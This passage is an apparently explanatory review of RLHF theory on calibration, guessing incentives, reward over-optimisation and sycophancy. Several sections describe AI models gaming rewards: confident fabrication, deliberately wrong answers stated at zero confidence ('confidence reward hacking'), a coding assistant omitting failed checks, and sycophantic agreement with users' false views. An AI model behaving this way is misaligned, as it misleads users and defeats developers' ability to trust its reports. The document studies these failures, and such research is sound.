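| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the evaluators found the fewest. Cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. But the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the table excludes those refusals. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements, though a useful check, are not strictly unbiased.

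When a separate group of people rated overall quality, factual errors lowered the score much less than refusals did. More assertive answers also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so this correlation doesn't show that people like assertiveness for its own sake. But a reward model trained on such ratings can still learn to score an assertive tone highly, and a model can change its tone, unlike its accuracy, without learning anything new.

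Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that this happens. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

### How training changes stated and unstated confidence

A cautious tone is useful only if it appears when the model is likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A model can express confidence through the probabilities it assigns to possible answers or by stating a number, and the two can differ.

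OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 shows that the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model's probabilities for the options had matched how often those options were correct. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining favours calibration. If a model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low, adjusting them would reduce its prediction errors, so training tends to correct them.

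Preference training does not push a model's probabilities to match how often its answers are right, and the formula for the optimal model suggests how calibration can be lost. Suppose a model faces many similar questions, giving option A a probability of 70% and option B a probability of 30%, and these match how often each is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. If training cannot tell these questions apart, setting the KL penalty weight β to 0.1 multiplies A's weight relative to B's by exp(4), or about 55, and the model then gives A 99% of the time. A is still right on only 70% of the questions, so the model's probabilities now reflect which answer to give more than how likely the answer is to be right.

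Training can also affect the confidence a model expresses in words. If evaluators prefer assertive answers, the reward model may favour them too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a reward which favours length and confidence over accuracy will push a model towards detailed fabrications. Hosking and colleagues' ratings make this plausible, but they measure people's judgements, not a reward model's scores.

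Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, report more recent measurements, though for reinforcement learning with checkable answers rather than human preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, on questions whose answers require combining two paragraphs, then asked it to state its confidence as a number. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily.

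After training with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's accuracy was 63% and its calibration error was 0.37. The two add up to 1, as they would if the model had claimed certainty every time. Its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 afterwards. The pretrained model's stated confidence was already far too high, so the good calibration of GPT-4's pretrained probabilities does not carry over to every model or every way of measuring confidence.

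### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to pretraining. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has no pattern from which to infer the missing ones. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but right-or-wrong grading discourages this because abstaining never scores better than guessing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 0.

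Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A developer who selects models by these scores will therefore prefer a model that guesses to an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty.

Human approval can make the incentive to guess even stronger. If evaluators approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right has a 55% chance of approval (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55). Admitting ignorance is the better strategy only if evaluators approve of it more than 55% of the time.

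Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A right answer would earn 1, "I don't know" would earn 0, and an error would cost t / (1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

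| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The right threshold depends on the use. A person brainstorming quiz questions may welcome a guess that would be dangerous in a hospital. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the threshold so that one model can do well at every threshold. They also want established benchmarks to adopt this practice, because an additional test of false answers would have little influence while the main rankings reward guessing.

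Models may not learn this behaviour easily. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier method, which put confidence targets in the prompt, failed to produce different behaviour at different targets, and proposes a new method for teaching models to adapt. A simpler approach is to give some reward for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. However, this approach fixes the model's level of caution during training, so users cannot ask for more or less.

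### Scores that reward an accurate statement of confidence

A reward can also make it worthwhile for a model to state its real chance of being right. Suppose the model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The squared-error score, also called the Brier score, is −(1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the average score is:

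−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the score is highest when q = p. With a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores −0.21 on average, stating 50% scores −0.25, and stating 100% scores −0.70.

On its own, this score can favor deliberate errors. A model could give an answer that is certainly wrong and state a confidence of 0, which earns 0 and beats −0.21. Damani and colleagues fix this by adding 1 point for a right answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns at most p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. An answer with a 30% chance of being right can earn 0.09 on average, while a deliberate error still earns 0.

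Not every score that rewards accurate confidence works this way. A common alternative gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. Even with an extra point for being right, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.31 on average, so a deliberate error with almost no stated confidence scores higher, at close to 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and report that it occurs on practical datasets. They also identify which rewards are immune to it. The squared-error version is immune only if the confidence score is weighted no more heavily than the point for being right.

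Tan and colleagues show that these rewards are closely related to the penalties for guessing. Suppose a model that states a confidence q, such as 80%, has to answer at every threshold t below q and abstain at every threshold above it. Adding up its points over all thresholds, with a weight of 2(1 − t), gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' reward. A developer who cares more about high-stakes uses can give more weight to high thresholds and still reward accurate confidence.

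Damani and colleagues trained their small model with this reward on 20,000 questions. They had removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Model | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
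| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with squared-error score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Calibration improved greatly on the trained task, with almost no loss of accuracy. It improved less on other datasets, and an average gap of 0.21 between stated confidence and accuracy could still mislead a user badly. Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence figure useful, because a model that was right 62% of the time could be perfectly calibrated by stating 62% for every answer. This model did somewhat better than that. When a right answer and a wrong answer from the trained task were compared, the model had stated higher confidence in the right one about 69% of the time.

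The experiment shows that reinforcement learning need not make a model overconfident. But it covers only one small model on questions with short answers, and it does not show whether stated confidence matches what the model represents internally.

### When nobody has the answer

The penalty for guessing and the squared-error score both require a known answer. If developers replace that answer with an evaluator's approval, the same scoring rewards the model for predicting approval. In the earlier case, a guess with a 30% chance of being right had a 55% chance of approval. A model trained on approval with the squared-error score would score best by stating 55% confidence. That figure would be calibrated to the evaluator's approval but badly overconfident about the facts.

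Developers need to help evaluators detect errors. Wen and colleagues list ways language models could help, such as dividing a task into smaller parts, writing tests for a program, or criticising an answer. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

Such help increases the reward for accuracy if it lowers approval of false answers more than approval of true ones. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the approval of wrong answers from 70% to 40% raises the reward for 10 more points of accuracy from 0.02 to 0.05. But the help must work on the errors that remain after training, and these may be unusually hard to spot. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of AI assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. In their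 own RLHF experiment, a probe that had almost perfectly detected deliberately planted flaws in another model's programs did little better than guessing.

Chandna and colleagues' rerun offers more recent, indirect evidence. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy and did not give them to the reward model. Once the reward model and the model in training both had access to the full passages, training raised accuracy by 23 points. An AI evaluator can therefore reward truth without an answer key if it has the relevant evidence and can use it. This case was favourable because the evidence was a story that fitted into the model's input. The result gives much less reason for confidence about a new scientific claim, where the evidence may be incomplete and the evaluator may share the mistakes of the model it judges.

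Lang and colleagues suggest combining many judgements that take little effort with fewer, more laborious ones made with full information. For the coding assistant, developers could rerun the checks on a random sample of programs. If rerunning a check always exposed an omitted failure, and the evaluator then scored it 0, omission would score, on average, 0.8 times the share of programs not inspected. Reporting the failure would score higher once developers inspected over 75% of programs. Scoring an exposed omission −3 instead would lower this threshold to about 16%, but developers would still need a check they could trust.

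## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward

Even if developers collect judgements carefully, their reward model will score some answers too high and others too low. Training then favours answers partly because they are good and partly because they are overrated. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a model's reward but makes the model worse by the standard developers care about. In a well-known case from 2016, an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the race.

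Theorists call the reward used in training a proxy and compare it with the true value, meaning what the developers want the reward to measure. The two can differ because evaluators make mistakes, because there is too little data, or because of distortion, the loss from using one reward to serve many people. Theorists usually take this gap as given and study what happens as optimisation gets stronger.

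### Proxies that training can raise without doing harm

The safest proxy would be one that training could raise without ever lowering the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. They study policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action. A language model is a policy whose actions are the tokens it writes. A proxy is hackable if there are any two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which:

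average proxy of π₁ > average proxy of π₂, but average true value of π₁ < average true value of π₂

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic, worth 1, than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2 together. But a proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random.

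This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, the proxy rises from 0.9 to 1 and the true value falls from 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can act at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same score. (The one exception is a true reward that is itself the same for every policy.)

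A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still give the worse of two language models a higher average score. Suppose three answers have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.6 and 0. A model that always writes the middle answer gets 0.6 from the proxy and 0.5 in true value. A model that writes the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time averages 0.55 on both. The model with the lower true value therefore gets the higher proxy score. For a single prompt, a useful proxy avoids every such conflict only if it equals the true value multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

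The problem remains even among policies that score well on the proxy or are nearly deterministic. It also remains under a limit on KL divergence, because the policies within that limit still include small variations in every direction. A useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of distinct policies, but this is a much weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, proves that a corrected reward is unhackable over a list of two policies, the reference policy and the policy that scores best on the corrected reward.

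The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a harmful change exists, not that training will make it, and it does not distinguish the loss of 0.05 in the three-answer example from a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It even counts policies with a low proxy score and an enormous true value, such as one where a robot learning to wash dishes finds a solution to climate change, which they note is very unlikely.

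They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and recommend checking the resulting policy before using it. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, and they acknowledge that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues report that, in experiments in 2022, Pan and colleagues optimised hand-written proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

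### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that ignore some of the things people value. In its example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and space on the page are limited, the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

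Developers can measure revenue and engagement quality most easily, so they use the sum of those two as the proxy. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, then shifts resources to the proxy:

| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
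| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Users benefit at first, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement quality. Later, each small gain in the proxy greatly reduces diversity and well-being. A developer who stopped checking the true value after the first improvement would miss the decline.

The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising a fixed, incomplete proxy can eventually push the true value below any chosen level, under these assumptions:

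- People want more of every attribute, but increasing one uses up resources that the others need.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level. Diminishing benefits and rising costs can produce this condition.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The system keeps optimising until the proxy approaches its maximum, or without end if it has none.

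Given these assumptions, the result holds whichever attributes the developers include and whatever algorithm they use.

Language models only partly fit the theorem's assumptions. Detail, warmth and caveats compete for space in an answer, but a reward model scores the whole answer and can learn to reward anything that evaluators notice. The attributes it omits are more likely to be ones evaluators cannot see, such as a check that the assistant ran but did not report. The KL penalty also normally stops training long before the proxy reaches its maximum. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to optimise one fixed reward indefinitely, but it does not predict that a typical training run will end badly.

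Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to have the system leave the omitted attributes unchanged. A suitable proxy then rises only when the true value does, but developers would need a way to protect attributes they have not listed. The second is to update the proxy regularly to cover whatever matters most at that point. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Developers who collect new comparisons between rounds of RLHF do something similar.

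### Adding independent error to the true value

A proxy can also include everything that matters but measure it with error. In the simplest model, each answer's proxy score is V + X, where V is its true value and X is an error unrelated to V. Suppose both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an average true value of 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of 0 is:

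average true value at proxy score u = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When true value and error have equal variances, stronger selection always raises average true value, but only by half as much as it raises the average proxy score. The rest of the gain is error. The best of 10 answers has an average proxy score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3.

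The outcome is very different if extreme errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. One example is Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, which also has a single central peak. It produces an error above 10 about once in 200 answers, while a standard normal distribution practically never does. The table gives the average true value of all answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, with V normal in both cases:

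| Proxy score above | With normal error | With heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 10.05 | 0.10 |

With heavy-tailed error, some selection raises the true value, but strong selection brings it back towards its average of 0. A proxy score of 10 could come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from an ordinary true value and an error of about 10. The even split is much more likely if both distributions are normal, but the single large error is more likely if the error is heavy-tailed. In that case, the reward model is probably wrong about an answer with a high score. About one answer in 200 scores above 10, so finding one doesn't require extreme selection.

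In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove both patterns for much broader classes of distribution, assuming the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the true value returns to its average as the threshold rises. If the error is sufficiently light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, the true value increases without limit.

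### Why a KL penalty does not always help

Kwa and colleagues show that the KL penalty can fail to keep a model away from answers with extreme errors, because the model can get a very high average reward from answers it hardly ever writes.

Suppose the error is t-distributed, as above, and a model behaves like the reference model 99.5% of the time and otherwise writes answers whose errors exceed 1,000. This raises the average reward by more than 5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.04. If the model instead departs from the reference only five times in a million, with errors above 1,000,000, the reward still rises by more than 5 and the divergence is below 0.0001. The average true value does not improve in either case. With normal error, the same gain in reward would require a KL divergence of at least 6.25.

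The exact solution for the best model also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. The sum Z(x) is then infinite however large β is, so no best model exists.

Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must find these nearly unchanged models. They think training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to keep increasing both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve the true value. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed level, because the model can then raise its reward mainly by making its rare errors more extreme. A light-tailed or bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. But a bounded reward can still score answers wrongly, and strong optimisation will still favour a bad answer that receives the maximum score.

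To see whether real rewards are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but were harder to classify for random strings of tokens. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Its KL divergence from the reference model would be about 13, because the reference model was so unlikely to write that sequence.

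This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models did not have the heavy-tailed problem, but their errors could still have been harmful. The theorems about light-tailed error require the error to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this is false in practice. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers and length makes answers worse, optimising for high scores can lower quality even though no single error is extreme.

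### Measured over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically, using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

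The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a / (2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, it reaches its peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1).

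The researchers chose the formula for the best-of-N curve using values of N up to 1,000, then found that it still fit for values up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula fitted after the fact. The fall in the gold reward shows that independent normal error cannot be the whole explanation. In the example where true value and error are both standard normal, the best achievable true value equals d, so it never falls as d increases.

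Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons generally gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

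*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data.

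These experiments are better evidence about ordinary training than the worst-case theorems, but they do not give developers a stopping point that works for every training run. The gold reward itself came from a model, and people might disagree with its scores. Each proxy also stayed fixed throughout training, whereas new comparisons could correct some of a proxy's errors before the policy learns to exploit them.

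### The largest reward gain for a given KL divergence

Gao and colleagues' curves describe what particular methods achieved. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the best result that any method could achieve on the reward it optimises. For the optimal model at a given β:

reward gain = β × [KL(π, ref) + KL(ref, π)]

This follows from the rearranged solution behind DPO, in which r = β log(π / ref) + β log Z. Subtracting the average of r over the reference model's answers from its average over the trained model's answers gives the formula, because the log Z terms cancel. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.5, training raised the probability of the preferred answer from 20% to 65% and the average reward by 0.45. The two KL divergences are 0.47 and 0.42, and half their sum is also 0.45.

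Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the best reward gain does not always grow with the square root of the KL divergence. They say their result disproves the earlier belief in this square-root rule, but the two agree exactly when rewards are normally distributed.

The gain also equals the covariance, over the reference model's answers, between the reward and exp(r / β) / Z(x), so developers can estimate the limit from those answers before training. In the experiments, this usually took fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt, although small values of β needed more. A similar covariance determines when training increases sycophancy.

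Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with this limit: best-of-N, PPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers within a group. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model on responding safely to harmful requests. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every KL divergence they tested, with N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good training settings.

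Best-of-N is efficient in this sense, but it has to generate N answers every time someone uses the model. Efficiency can also be a disadvantage when the reward is wrong, because a method closer to the limit gets more proxy reward but not necessarily more true value. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N both improved the gold reward and over-optimised at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning did, and that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

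### Averaging several reward models

Errors in the reward become more damaging as β falls. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.5 points, the exact solution multiplies that answer's weight by an extra factor of exp(0.5 / β), which is 1.6 when β = 1 and 148 when β = 0.1.

One remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores (an ensemble). Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n reward models, the expected loss in true value from using the average instead of the true reward shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that the scores lie within fixed limits, that the reward models are independent samples from the same training process, and that their errors average out to zero for each answer.

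The last assumption is the most important. Suppose each model's error consists of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a shared tendency to overrate flattering answers by 0.5 points. Averaging 100 models reduces the noise to 0.1 but leaves the 0.5-point bias unchanged. Models that learn from the same evaluators are likely to share those evaluators' biases. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic errors to future work.

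Ensembles therefore protect well against accidents of training, but poorly against mistakes that most evaluators make. Earlier experiments cited by Monteiro Paes and colleagues fit this view. Coste and colleagues found evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking, and a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues found that they do not eliminate it.

### Why unwanted answers keep some probability

Even with a perfectly accurate reward, the optimal model can still produce any answer that the reference model could. This is because the factor exp(r / β) in the exact solution is greater than zero whenever the reward is finite and β is positive. Dutt and colleagues call this support-preserving alignment and conclude that reweighting probabilities cannot delete a behaviour.

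The remaining probability may be extremely small. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 3 points below everything else. With β = 0.5, the probability falls to about 1 in 40,000. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 1 in a million billion, which is effectively zero.

Supervised training doesn't produce exact zeros either, because language models normally give every possible token some probability. Developers have more reason to worry about prompts where the reward model fails to give the harmful answer a low score, because training may leave that answer's probability almost unchanged or even raise it.

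### How well training carries over to new prompts

Developers train on a sample of prompts and hope that the model will do well on others. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can, under certain assumptions. The paper bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, measured by average reward minus the KL penalty. This bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training prompts, so four times as many prompts would about halve it.

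They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer, and that the trained model has the matching exponential form. They also need feature coverage, meaning that as n grows, the training prompts come to include almost every combination of features that new prompts will use. The part of any new example that the training data does not cover must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

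The bound applies to training that has fully converged. In Li and colleagues' analysis, ordinary gradient ascent needs about n² steps to get the same rate, where n is the number of prompts, and the version that uses one prompt at a time needs about n⁴. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million steps for the first and a trillion for the second. These are upper bounds, not estimates of training time, and real training could be much faster. Li and colleagues checked the predicted rates only in simulations.

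This is a useful positive result about learning from limited prompts, but it does not resolve the worries about imperfect rewards. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward is available during training and does not have to be learned from comparisons. If developers use a flawed reward instead, then by the same reasoning the model will reliably pursue the flawed reward on new prompts.

### What each result rules out

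A worst-case theorem shows that a failure is possible, so developers cannot assume it won't happen. To predict how a real system will behave, they also need to measure, for example, how its reward model's errors are distributed and how people rate its answers as training continues.

| Result | Kind of result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable proxies (Skalse and colleagues) | Worst case | Policies can act at random | A useful but inexact proxy that is safe under every change of policy | Training that never makes a harmful change |
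| Omitted values (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | Limit of endless optimisation | Shared resources, a fixed proxy, and omitted attributes that can fall far enough | Safely optimising an incomplete proxy forever | Early gains, and further gains if people update the proxy |
| Light-tailed error (Kwa and colleagues) | Limit of strong optimisation | Error independent of true value, and no upper limit on true value | Error cancelling all the gains | Losses when error depends on true value |
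| Heavy-tailed error (Kwa and colleagues) | Worst case for the KL penalty | Proxy much heavier-tailed than true value | Relying on a KL penalty alone | Good results with light-tailed or bounded rewards |
| Over-optimisation curves (Gao and colleagues) | Fit to experiments | Fixed proxies, with a model in place of human evaluators | Independent normal error as the full explanation of those experiments | Different peaks in other systems |
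| Largest reward gain (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | Exact for the optimal model | KL divergence measures distance from the reference model | A larger gain in the same reward at the same KL divergence | A rise or fall in true value |
| Reward ensembles (Monteiro Paes and colleagues) | Bound on average loss | Bounded scores, independent models, and errors that average to zero | Large losses from random error in a big enough ensemble | Losses from shared biases |
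| Support preservation (Dutt and colleagues) | Exact for the optimal model | Finite reward and positive β | Reducing a possible answer's probability to exactly zero | A probability too small to matter |
| New prompts (Li and colleagues) | Bound that holds with high probability | Known linear reward and feature coverage | A large shortfall after training on enough prompts | Any harm from errors in a learned reward |

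## How a small bias in feedback becomes sycophancy

A model is sycophantic if it endorses a user's view because the user holds it, even when the view is false. In the essay example, a sycophantic model praises an argument that depends on a misread statistic. If many evaluators slightly prefer responses that agree with them, strong optimisation can make the model routinely agree with users.

### The early evidence

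In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested models with prompts in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. According to the summary of their result in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and RLHF neither added to this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy, although later models trained to follow instructions clearly agreed with users.

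Also in 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants they tested, and looked for a cause in the preference data. Evaluators were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This bias in the data doesn't show how much training on it changes a model, though many later papers treated it as the explanation for sycophancy.

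### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change from the exact solution for the best model. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false view and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z(x)

The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(r / β), the exponential weight that training gives each answer. Agreement with false views therefore rises exactly when it is positively correlated with this weight. (In Shapira and colleagues' own notation, β is the inverse of the penalty weight used here, so their large β means strong optimisation.)

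Under weak optimisation, exp(r / β) is close to 1 + r / β, and the formula becomes approximately:

change in agreement rate = p × (1 − p) × gap / β

Here p is the reference model's agreement rate, and the gap is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a false view 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns 0.5 more than every correction. This mild bias corresponds to evaluators choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreement by exp(0.5), or 1.65. Agreement then has a weight of 0.33 against 0.8 for correction, so the rate of agreement rises to 29%. With β = 0.25, the factor is exp(2), or 7.39, and the rate rises to 65%. The approximation for weak optimisation gives 28% and 52%, which is close to the exact rate in the first case but well below it in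 the second.

| Reference model agrees | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 13% |

The lower rows show why training barely changes a model that is already certain of its answer. The model almost never writes an agreeing answer, so training has very little to reweight, and p × (1 − p) is close to zero. But at β = 0.1, even a model that initially agreed 1% of the time ends up agreeing more than half the time.

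Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N, where an answer's weight depends on how its reward ranks among those of the reference model's answers.

### How choices create the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues predict the reward gap from evaluators' choices between two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If evaluators choose the agreeing answer with probability P, the log-odds are log(P / (1 − P)), which is about 0.5 when P is 62%. When their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is exactly the average of these log-odds over all such pairs.

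A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive gap. Suppose that agreeing answers all score 0.5, nine in ten corrections score 0, and the remaining corrections are so clear and tactful that they score 6. Evaluators choose the agreeing answer in 56% of comparisons, because they usually see it next to an ordinary correction. But corrections score 0.6 on average, so the gap is −0.1 and training reduces the rate of agreement, from 20% to 1% when β = 1. Shapira and colleagues use the opposite exception in their proof, a small group of agreeing answers that evaluators overwhelmingly reject.

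Whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on the strength of optimisation. If the best corrections score 3 instead of 6, the gap is +0.2 and very weak optimisation raises agreement slightly. But with β = 1, agreement falls to 12%, because the exponential weights the few highest-scoring answers most heavily.

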